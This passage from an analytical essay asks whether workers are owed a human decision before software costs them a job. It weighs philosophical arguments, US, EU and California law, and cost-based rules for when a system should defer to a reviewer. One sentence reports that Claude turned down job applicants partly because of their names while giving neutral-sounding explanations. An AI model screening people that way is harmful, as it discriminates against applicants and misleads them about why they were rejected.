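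An employer can also measure whether the review works by adding test files to the reviewer's queue. Some would contain known errors, such as a faulty time clock or a shift changed the night before, and others would be files the employer has checked thoroughly and found sound. The share of planted errors she catches estimates c, and the share of sound recommendations she overturns estimates w. The number of overrides alone gives neither, because a reviewer may approve all 100 recommendations either because the system is excellent or because she has stopped reading the files.

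## Is a worker owed a human decision even if a machine is more accurate?

Suppose an employer tests its reviewers in this way and finds that they make its decisions worse. A careful and informed employer would have kept 10 of every 100 workers the managers dismiss, but only 4 of every 100 the software dismisses on its own. No firm could establish such numbers today, but assuming them makes it easier to see whether a worker could have any complaint that isn't about mistakes.

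Suppose a man in the same warehouse has overslept a dozen times and ignored two warnings, with no cancelled bus to blame. One morning his pass stops working, and he learns from a message on his phone that he has been dismissed. Any decent manager would have dismissed him too. If he has a grievance, it must be about how the firm reached the decision or how it told him.

### What "dehumanizing" could mean

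He might call the experience dehumanizing, a word that comes up often in this debate. Fritts and Cabrera try to define it in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*. They begin with a 2019 survey by the HR Research Institute, which drew 484 responses from personnel professionals and found that their most common ethical worry about hiring software was that it would dehumanize recruitment. Fritts and Cabrera go through eight senses of the word from the scholarly literature, including treating people merely as means, denying their individuality, and thinking of them as subhuman. They conclude that the respondents meant something milder, the removal of the human presence from a process where people had taken it for granted.

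Removing the human presence isn't always wrong, since nobody objects when a robot vacuums the floor. Fritts and Cabrera think it is suspect in hiring because software brings in "artificial values", a term they take from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. These are goals set by someone else that are much clearer than the ones people really have, as a count of retweets is clearer than the wish for one's friends' admiration. They imagine a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. The judges go home early, and an algorithm will score a film of her dancing instead. She fears that she can't express herself to a machine, and that even winning the place would be hollow because her dancing moved nobody.

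Only the first fear carries over to dismissal. A worker pleading for his job also relies on tone and expression to show that he means it. But dismissal isn't something a worker does to move a judge, and being rejected by something that never knew him might even hurt less. Artificial clarity isn't limited to software either. "Three late arrivals in a month" is as clear as a retweet count, and a manager who follows that rule to the letter has artificial values too. Fritts and Cabrera also admit that judges who can be moved by a dancer can turn against her because she looks like somebody they disliked. So if removing people from a dismissal decision is wrong, there must be some further reason.

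### Respect from someone who could be in his place

One candidate is a lack of recognition respect, which means giving proper weight, in deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. The philosopher Stephen Darwall described it in 1977. People are entitled to it simply as people, so a hopeless employee has as much claim to it as a brilliant one. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, uses it in an argument that is meant to hold even when the machine is right:

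1. Whoever makes a life-changing decision about someone owes that person recognition respect.
2. Showing it takes more than reaching the right answer. Somebody has to endorse the decision as their own, knowing what it will do to this person's life, and communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability.
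4. So if a machine decides and nobody takes up the decision, the person doesn't get the respect he deserves, even if every human expert would have agreed with the result.

Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, whose roles already give them duties to particular people. She expects the right to a human decision to cover liberty, health and relationships, and doesn't mention jobs. Extending the right to dismissal is an inference, but the evidence on what people lose when they lose their work supports it. A manager who has worked beside someone for years plausibly owes him something that a stranger doesn't. The inference is weaker for a courier who has never had a manager, though a defender could say that the lack of a manager is part of what is wrong with how platforms treat couriers.

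The second premise allows more use of software than it seems to. Susienka objects to people who merely report an AI's conclusion. But suppose a manager reads the man's file, checks the software's grounds, decides he would do the same, and tells the man in person. The manager has then borne the moral weight of the decision, even though the software reached it first. Susienka doubts that many people would take such care, and the evidence that reviewers sometimes defer to machines gives her some support. That is a reason to distrust careless reviews, but it doesn't show that respect requires the manager to decide before seeing the software's conclusion.

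She also argues that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. Someone who feels the weight of applying a rule will keep asking whether it is a good one. A manager who has to dismiss a woman in person over a cancelled bus may go back and change the handbook, whereas software could apply the same rule a thousand times without troubling anyone.

Susienka doesn't want to force human decisions on anyone, and she would let people who have suffered from biased officials choose an AI judge. If she is correct, the right to a human decision belongs to the worker, who can waive it.

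### Judging a worker on her own case

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) centres on individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A system that learns from past dismissals generalises from them, so Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. The argument does not depend on how often the system is wrong.

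Susienka similarly objects to being judged by her zip code and her parents' actions, but she goes too far in adding that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". If a drug helps nine patients in ten, that is a good reason to give it to the next one. The problem is that a generalisation leaves open whether a particular person is the exception.

Human managers generalise as well. A manager who doesn't believe the story about the bus because "they all say that" is comparing the worker with everybody who has made excuses before her. He could hardly avoid this, since without earlier cases he would have no idea whether twenty minutes late was a lot. Comparison can also help the worker. If two of her colleagues come in late and nobody minds, she has a complaint only because someone can compare her case with theirs.

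Under a more defensible version of individual justice, nobody should lose a job because of a generalisation without a chance to show that it doesn't fit her, and whoever hears her must be able to make an exception. Software with a fixed list of inputs can't offer this. A language model that interviewed her could take in a fact that no earlier file contained, but models have failed in experiments to balance a rule against a person's circumstances, which is a good reason not to rely on one yet. This version therefore favours a human listener for now, but it doesn't rule out a machine doing the job later. It also gives the man who overslept a small complaint, even though he had no excuse, because the firm never asked whether he had one.

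### Someone who can be blamed

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, compares algorithms to such creatures and argues that they can't answer for what they do:

1. To be answerable is to be able to recognise other people's moral claims, and to be open to blame for ignoring them.
2. This requires responding to moral reasons, and a reason moves only someone who cares about what is at stake.
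3. Nothing can care about hurting people, or understand what hurting them means, if it has never felt pleasure or pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they aren't answerable. The people who design, commission and supervise them are.

Véliz supports her argument by saying that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it one way or another. That claim now looks dated, because Luna changed its recommendation after a staff member told it something new in ordinary English. Véliz could reply that the message was just an input to Luna, because nothing mattered to it. Her argument would then depend almost entirely on her claims about feeling. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient, and points to psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion doesn't produce a moral agent.

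Véliz's practical conclusion is easier to accept. Locking a robot in a cell would be for show, and blaming software would let the people behind it escape blame. But her conclusion doesn't require that the person who answers for a decision be the one who made it, as the example of psychopaths shows. If the warehouse manager were a psychopath, then on Véliz's account he couldn't appreciate the moral reasons against a cruel dismissal. The worker could still hold the firm responsible for putting him in charge, and she could hold it responsible for its software in the same way.

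Answering for the decision takes more than paying compensation. If the man asks "Why me?" and his manager can only say that the score was 0.8, he hasn't been given an answer. The manager needs to know which reasons produced the decision and have the power to reverse it if those reasons are bad. If a firm can't get faithful explanations from its software, making a manager responsible for the decision won't give the man an answer.

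### Understanding the place where one works

In *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh (2022) imagines a society that a completely trustworthy oracle declares just. A central algorithm, too complex for anyone but an oracle to understand, distributes the society's benefits and burdens. Many people feel that something is still wrong with this society, although by assumption nobody in it suffers an injustice.

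Drawing on Hegel, Vredenburgh argues that people can't help taking some attitude towards the institutions that shape their lives, whether they endorse, tolerate or resist them. To be free, they need an attitude that fits what the institution is really like, which requires understanding how it works and what, if anything, justifies it. Because work takes up so much of most people's lives, explanations of how a workplace runs are valuable for their own sake, as well as for catching errors. People who can't get these explanations are alienated even if their employer treats them justly.

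Such explanations also help people do their jobs, because no job description covers everything. A packer who knows that lateness stops the line can ring ahead when she is delayed, but if she knows only that her score has fallen, she can't tell what would help. The man who overslept is leaving, but the colleagues who saw his pass stop working will want to know how their employer treats people.

*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argues that employees of a human boss can at least use their social skills to guess what he will do. Some gig workers say they can neither anticipate nor easily contest the decisions of the software that manages them. The article describes a diner in a similar position, who always orders the healthiest dish and always gets something else, so choosing does her no good.

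How predictable a human decision is depends on the manager, and software that applies a published three-strikes rule is far easier to predict than a manager with a temper. Vredenburgh's argument applies as much to a manager who refuses to explain himself as to an opaque algorithm. She asks only that explanations be available, since making sure that everybody understands them could be an intolerable burden. Whether a person or a machine decides, an employer could satisfy both arguments by keeping the system stable and giving an honest account of its rules and their purpose.

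### The case for a better machine

In the firm with the accurate software, a right to a human decision would lead to six more wrongful dismissals in every 100. The people wrongly dismissed have dignity too, and a worker who doesn't know whether she will be one of them has good reason to prefer the software. The right would also do nothing for a woman whose manager dismisses her because he dislikes her accent, since he shows her no respect even though he is human.

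Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, sets out the fullest version of this case. He argues that no general justification for such a right succeeds, although Susienka lists him among its supporters. He writes about state decisions, including welfare and bail, but most of his points also apply to employers.

Huq doubts that facing a human official is more dignified than facing a machine. In a busy welfare office or court, a powerful stranger may rank people in a few minutes, discuss their failings in front of others, and take a dislike to them. A machine doesn't despise anyone, so its decision may do less harm to a person's sense of standing. Huq also doesn't think the state always owes people reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns down cases without explanation. And software does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose its goals and data.

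Huq gives more attention to the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq's objection to giving everyone in her position such an official is that people with bad cases will appeal too, and officials can't reliably tell them from people with good ones. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, his short essay in Psyche, gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved.

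Suppose the software dismisses 1,000 workers, 40 of them wrongly. Twenty of those 40 appeal, along with 200 of the workers who were rightly dismissed. A manager reinstates 15 of the 20, but also 30 of the 200 because their stories are convincing. The number of wrong outcomes rises from 40 to 55, made up of 30 mistaken reinstatements and 25 wrongful dismissals, including those of the 20 workers who were too discouraged to appeal.

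Huq also points to what happened after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that federal sentencing guidelines, a very simple kind of algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Wider differences don't prove that sentences got worse, since some may reflect facts the guidelines left out, but Huq sees little sign that they do.

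He concludes that people should have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For a lateness score s between 0 and 1, this means

P(late again | score = s) = s

If a score is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 workers who score 0.8 should be late again. Huq's standard is broader and includes testing for bias and correcting faults in the whole system instead of one case at a time. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets him as favouring better decisions, whether people or machines make them. On that interpretation, an employer would have to test its managers as strictly as its software, which hardly any employer does.

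Huq's argument is very strong if a dismissal is mainly a prediction. But even a perfectly calibrated score can't determine whether the dispatch worker's employer should dismiss her or change her hours. Huq does accept that someone may have a legitimate complaint when an algorithm settles a question of cause or values, though he would call it a complaint about using the wrong method. He also argues that a hearing adds little where a rule fixes in advance which facts count. That is true of a speed limit, but a handbook that makes three late arrivals "grounds for discipline" permits a dismissal without requiring one, so other facts still count.

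Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often leave out what can't be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. A real firm that claimed error rates of 4 and 10 might therefore be comparing answers to two different questions, such as who will be late and who deserves to be dismissed.

The appeals in the example also do less damage than they appear to, because they cut wrongful dismissals from 40 to 25. In the other 30 mistakes, people kept jobs they should have lost. Huq warns against ignoring such mistakes, because a person wrongly released on bail may commit a violent crime, and a benefit paid to the wrong person may leave less for someone in need. Keeping an unreliable packer, however, usually does much less harm.

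### What people say, and how much it proves

Many people dislike the idea of a machine deciding. Huq quotes a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, in which some people thought it unfair in itself for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. Felix reacted similarly to working under Luna. The personnel professionals in the 2019 survey agreed, but they run the process that software might take over. Only about 10% of them said their companies used AI heavily in hiring, so most were presumably giving their expectations rather than reporting what applicants had told them.

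Other evidence is harder to interpret. Most patients in a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care can also involve a human doctor. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, which suggests people's preference for human decisions depends on which humans they have in mind. An Amazon warehouse worker quoted by Fritts and Cabrera felt like "a cog in the system", but he was describing his relationship with supervisors and staff.

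Even if everyone surveyed thought a procedure was unfair, that wouldn't show that it was. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city returned to human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes, leaving more in the ground regardless of how residents felt about the change. People can also feel fairly treated when they aren't. The job applicants whom Claude turned down partly because of their names would have read a neutral-sounding explanation and had no reason to object.

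People's reactions still matter, because humiliation is a harm in itself and a complaint may reveal a fault that nobody has measured. Being heard may also affect how people behave afterwards. Huq cites research by Tom Tyler and others linking fair treatment by officials, including a chance to speak, with greater willingness to obey the law. Later work has challenged that research.

People's reactions matter most to the argument from respect, because what counts as an insult depends partly on convention. A dismissal by text message is insulting in part because people take it that way. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be a similar habit, and that today's children will find machine decisions ordinary. He may be right about the insult, but getting used to the system won't help the dispatch worker if she has nobody to tell about her mother.

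### Who has to listen, answer or decide

The firm could meet most of these complaints and still let its software make the original decision. Under Vredenburgh's argument, it must explain its rules and their purpose. Individual justice, in its defensible form, requires a hearing before the dismissal takes effect, with someone who can make an exception. At present that should be a person, but under this argument a machine could fill the role if it were shown to listen and make exceptions well. Under Véliz's argument, a human being must answer for the result, and therefore needs to know the real reasons and have the power to undo the decision.

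Susienka's argument requires a human decider, because it holds that no dismissal should take effect until somebody has adopted the decision as their own. The argument that people must set priorities among values also requires one whenever the firm's rules leave open how much nine good years should count. Under either argument, the manager may still read the software's forecast before deciding.

A human decision need not mean that the six extra workers lose their jobs. Suppose the firm dismisses people only when the software recommends it and a manager, after hearing the worker, agrees. The manager can then stop some of the software's wrongful dismissals but can't add any, so there will be no more of them than if the software had decided alone. The firm will keep some people it could fairly have dismissed, and its managers will spend time on hearings that change nothing. A hearing probably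 wouldn't have saved the job of the man who overslept, but he would have heard the decision from someone who had listened to him and was prepared to defend it.

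## What does the law require before a system's output costs someone a job?

Some workers already have a legal right to be heard before they lose their jobs. In the leading American case, James Loudermill, a security guard for the Cleveland schools, had written on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The school board later discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without asking him about it. He said he had thought the offence was only a misdemeanour.

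In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that if the law protects a public employee from dismissal without good cause, the employer must state the charges, explain its evidence and hear the employee's side before dismissing them. The hearing can be short, because a fuller one can follow. The Court pointed out that even where the facts are clear, dismissal may not be the right response, and that the employee's only real chance to ask for leniency usually comes before the employer acts. The warehouse worker likewise needs a chance to mention the bus before her manager chooses a response.

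The right is narrow, though, because the US Constitution restrains governments, not private firms. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without a hearing or a good reason.

India's Supreme Court went further in the same year, in *Olga Tellis v. Bombay Municipal Corporation*. The city wanted to evict people who lived on its pavements to be near their work. The court held that the constitutional right to life includes a right to livelihood, since nobody can live without the means of living. It also said that people should be heard before they are evicted, because a hearing can prevent mistakes and because taking part in a decision about their own lives is a matter of dignity. The second reason is close to the moral argument that a worker is owed a hearing even if it changes nothing. But the court allowed the evictions to go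 ahead after the monsoon. The right to livelihood gave the pavement dwellers a claim to a fair procedure, but most of them could still lose their homes and their work.

### A score that teachers couldn't check

Houston's school district scored its teachers with software from SAS, a company. The software compared pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results, and attributed the difference to the teacher. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores.

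In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' union take its claim about unfair procedure to trial. A teacher could not tell whether her score reflected her teaching, a data-entry error or a bug in the code. Correcting one score would also have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which might have changed other teachers' scores. The judge accepted that SAS, the company that produced the scores, could keep its trade secrets. But if that secrecy prevented teachers from challenging their scores, the remedy was for the district to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers.

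The same judge rejected the claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the constitutional test for that is very lenient and lets governments use imprecise measures. So the ruling protected teachers from scores they couldn't check, but not from a poor measure of teaching. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to verify.

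### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing a job counts as such an effect. The article allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a specific law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, give her point of view, and contest the decision.

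The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Courts have made it much harder for a firm to avoid the article by having an employee click "approve", or by buying the score from another company and leaving its own staff to act on it.

Uber closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' role was much more than symbolic, and that it had given the drivers no chance to tell their side before it closed their accounts. In a related ruling the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing firm, to tell drivers how it used scores that estimated their probability of fraud. The Uber ruling requires a firm to prove human review,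 which is sensible because some reviewers readily defer to a machine.

Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on scores that one company calculates and another uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise each company could say the other was responsible, and people in the woman's position would lose the protection of Article 22. The same reasoning would apply to an employer that buys reliability scores from a software vendor and nearly always acts on them.

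*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Explaining how a change in her data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she gets to see.

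A warehouse that uses a points system could easily meet this standard by telling the worker that two late arrivals would have left her below the threshold. A firm that relies on a language model may find it much harder, because the model's explanation may not reflect how it produced its output, and the firm might not know which principles were actually applied.

In October 2022 a young courier died in Florence after a collision during a delivery. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery firm Glovo, then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. No person seems to have made that decision. Anyone who knew about the crash would have stopped the message, but the firm's process could close an account without anyone knowing the circumstances. Italy's data protection authority investigated, and in November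 2024 it fined Foodinho five million euros for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Among other breaches, the firm had used automated systems to assign work and block accounts without properly giving riders a way to reach a person and contest the result.

The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, calls this a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision, and EDRi fears that automation would become the default in areas such as employment. The change may not survive, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to remove it. The Council agreed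 its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists many changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The Council's text did not change the law, because negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position.

### A rule that a human being must decide

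The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, which avoids the argument about whether a decision was "solely" automated. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a person the worker can discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

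A firm could still try to satisfy Article 10 by appointing someone who approves every recommendation. The directive partly guards against this by requiring platforms to give the people who oversee a system enough training and the authority to override its decisions. It also forbids platforms to punish those people for doing that job. Ibrahim Diallo's managers could not override the automated processes that removed him from his building. But the directive does not clearly guarantee workers a chance to speak before the decision, as the US Supreme Court did for Loudermill, so a courier may hear the reasons only on the day she loses her income.

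The human-decision rule covers people who are genuinely self-employed as well as employees, which matters because platforms usually treat their workers as self-employed. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive also bars platforms from monitoring workers' private conversations or tracking them off duty. So a platform that wants to know why a courier has started working less reliably can't read her private messages to find out and will have to ask her.

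EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law, and most missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a survey by EUobserver, lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the four that met it. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only three, with Lithuania not among them. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft by late November, although the chamber representing its federal states had asked for a bill in September, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency.

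The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has turned it into national law. A courier in Berlin whose app locks her out can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly, but that again raises the question of whether the decision was solely automated. The Commission can take late governments to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay 34 million euros in 2025 for its delay in implementing a different directive.

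Commitment varies even among the four. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that there must never be a situation in which "an algorithm takes away a person's livelihood". He also said Estonia would adopt only the required minimum. A researcher who studies Estonian couriers complained that workers' representatives seemed to be missing from the discussions.

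In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted a convention that requires platforms to disclose automated decisions and provide human review. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with the US government against. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, so a global standard may follow slowly. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* calls its wording on automated decisions vague.

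### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

Luna's shop is in San Francisco, and California has since passed a law about recommendations like Luna's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets duties that depend on how much an employer relies on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone.

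- The employer may never rely solely on the system.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it.
- The employer must then send the employee a separate written notice with the decision. It has to state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output, and name someone to contact.
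- On request, the employer must describe the employee's own data that the system used.

One weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, rather than with personnel files, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. In the warehouse, a reviewer could check the flag for three late arrivals against the time clock, find three late arrivals, and approve the dismissal.

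The word "incomplete" could help, since a file that omits the cancelled bus is arguably incomplete. But nobody has to look for missing information or ask the worker, who is notified only once the decision has been made. Review works better in an example from a National Law Review article, where software flags an employee for chronic absence and a reviewer sees in her file that she is on legally protected leave. The dispatch worker's file doesn't explain her late arrivals, so a reviewer could confirm all of them without learning the reason.

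Andon Labs could probably have complied with the law without changing its decision or finding out why the employee kept coming late. Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee seems to fit the law's definition of a system's output. The company's staff knew about the earlier formal conversations and could have checked the 17 late arrivals against the clock. If they had relied primarily on Luna, the employee would also have received the notice and could have asked for a description of the data.

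Newsom had vetoed a broader bill with the same nickname in 2025. In his veto letter, quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he objected that the bill's "unfocused notification" requirements would fall on businesses using even harmless tools. According to another article in the National Law Review, the new law omits parts of the 2025 bill, which would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, protected independent contractors, and in most cases required employers to tell workers about a system before using it.

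Legislators narrowed the 2026 bill as well. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it once protected "workers", covered the deactivation of accounts, and entitled people to a copy of the last twelve months of their data. An early version also let workers sue for damages themselves. By the end it protected "employees", and its main duties no longer mentioned deactivation, though the word still appears in a clause about the burden of proof.

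A driver who is legally an independent contractor therefore gets no protection in California when an app closes her account, the decision the European directive was written to control. Job applicants aren't protected either. Unions can agree to waive the law in a contract that provides other protection from algorithmic management, and the law exempts some systems that federal aviation or defence rules require. The law may also not cover an employer that uses software to cut someone's shifts until she resigns, unless a court treats the cut as discipline.

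Once somebody shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers, who seldom know how a firm uses its software. But the civil penalty is only 500 dollars per violation. If a firm thought it had a one in twenty chance of paying, the average penalty for skipping a review would be 25 dollars, probably less than an hour of the reviewer's pay. The risk of injunctions, punitive damages and lawyers' fees adds to the deterrent. According to a third National Law Review article, employees may also try to sue under a separate California statute that lets them enforce labour law on the state's behalf.

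### Which of the five steps the rules protect

| Rule | Steps it mainly protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Loudermill* and *Olga Tellis* | Establishing the facts, weighing circumstances and choosing a response, because the person speaks first | Most dismissals by private firms |
| The Houston ruling | Establishing the facts and applying the rule, because teachers must be able to check the score | Whether the score measures good teaching |
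| GDPR, Article 22 | Applying the rule, through the explanation; weighing circumstances, when a person with real power hears the objection | Decisions in which somebody takes a genuine part |
| Platform Work Directive | Choosing a response and answering for it | A clear right to speak before the decision |
| SB 947 | Establishing the facts, and part of answering for the choice | Weighing circumstances, choosing a milder response, and everyone who is not an employee |

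No rule in the table would have required the warehouse manager to offer a 6:30 start. A hearing lets the worker suggest one, and a human decision-maker can agree to it, but the employer still decides how much nine good years or a cancelled bus should count. In many countries, ordinary unfair dismissal law gives a tribunal some say over that decision.

### What employers object to

Employers have resisted these rules. European employers' groups have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the Platform Work Directive. In California, hospitals opposed SB 947 as part of a coalition, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

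Their complaint about paperwork was partly reasonable as an objection to the 2025 bill, which would have required notices about tools that never led to anyone losing a job. It is a much weaker objection to requiring a single notice to someone the firm is dismissing or disciplining anyway.

A better objection is that SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies", so a firm whose manager reads a score and then a personnel file can't be sure which duties apply. The vagueness could hurt workers just as much, because a firm can claim the score was only one factor among many. In Europe the difficulty is that national laws differ, so a platform working in several countries will have to follow several versions of the rules. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that Poland's draft goes well beyond the directive's minimum. A simpler law might require a human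 decision and a hearing for every dismissal, so nobody would need to measure how much the software contributed.

Speed matters most when someone may be dangerous. If a platform's software detects that a stranger has taken over a driver's account, waiting for a person to decide could put passengers at risk. The Supreme Court addressed a similar worry in *Loudermill*, suggesting that an employer who sees a serious hazard can suspend the employee with pay until the hearing. A platform could do something similar by keeping trained staff on duty to decide on urgent suspensions and by paying wrongly suspended drivers for the work they lost. That would cost money, but a delay is much harder on a driver who lives on this week's fares than on the platform.

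The most serious objection is that a law like SB 947 may discourage the use of good software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) acknowledges that automated systems can find patterns in enormous sets of data far faster and on a far larger scale than people can. If a California firm relies primarily on such a system, it has to corroborate the output, send a notice and describe the data. If a manager dismisses an employee on a hunch that she will be late, the law requires none of this, though his forecast is probably no better than the software's and may well be worse. A firm could go back to hunches to avoid these requirements. Giving every employee the hearing that Loudermill won would remove that incentive, because the firm would have to listen to her whether a manager or a program had found the fault.

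## When should a system refuse or hand over the decision?

A firm that gives every employee a hearing still has to decide what its software may do before the hearing. It could let the software settle some cases alone, have it pass others to a person, or keep it out of dismissals. A system defers when it passes the decision to a person, with or without a recommendation, and refuses when it declines to make or recommend the decision. Engineers have studied deferral since the early days of machines that read written characters, and their work shows fairly precisely what an employer needs to know to use it well.

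### Putting a price on a mistake

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that sorts things into categories should decline to sort one. His answer, now called Chow's rule, is to compare the average cost of each option. Say a firm lets software handle lateness, and let p be the probability that the grounds for dismissing a particular worker are sound. The firm puts the cost of wrongly dismissing someone at 20, the cost of wrongly keeping someone at 2, and the cost of a human review at 1. If reviewers always get the answer right, the average costs are:

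- dismiss: 20(1 − p)
- keep: 2p
- defer: 1

Dismissing the worker has a lower expected loss than a review only if 20(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.95. Keeping her has a lower expected loss than a review only if 2p < 1, which means p < 0.5. So the system should dismiss her above 0.95, keep her below 0.5, and defer in between. At p = 0.9, for example, the expected loss is 2 for dismissing her, 1.8 for keeping her and 1 for a review, so the system should defer.

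The range for deferral is lopsided because one mistake is worse than the other. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a simpler version in which either mistake carries a loss of 1 and a review carries a loss of c, so the system defers whenever p is between c and 1 − c. The same paper points out that a system doesn't need to estimate p precisely. If the upper limit is 0.8, it has to determine whether p is above 0.8, but not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

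Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to obtain in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. If the software gives a worker a probability of 0.96 and the true probability is 0.85, the firm dismisses her at an average cost of 3, when a review would have cost 1.

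The figure of 20 for the loss from a wrongful dismissal is a bigger problem. If the firm raises it to 100, the upper limit rises to 0.99. If the firm counts only its own losses, such as finding a replacement and occasionally paying a legal claim, it might settle on 3. The upper limit then falls to 0.67, and the software may dismiss someone when there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the grounds are unsound. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. Chow's rule requires a number for the loss of a livelihood but provides no way to choose it. The studies of death and distress after job loss support a high number, but they don't establish a specific one.

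The calculation also works backwards, which may be its best use here. If a firm's software dismisses people without a review at a threshold of 0.8, the firm is treating a wrongful dismissal as no worse than five reviews, because 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. If each review takes a manager two hours, the firm has valued the worker's job at ten hours of the manager's time. If the employer would be embarrassed to defend that figure to its staff, the threshold is too low.

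### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

Real reviewers approve some bad recommendations and overrule some good ones. If a reviewer approves a quarter of the unsound dismissals that reach her and never overrules a sound one, deferring costs 1 + 5(1 − p). Deferring is then worthwhile only when p is between about 0.86 and 0.93, instead of between 0.5 and 0.95. If she approves 45% of the unsound ones, no value of p makes deferring worthwhile, and the firm would do as well to rely on the software alone. Improving the review would be better still, but Chow's rule treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed.

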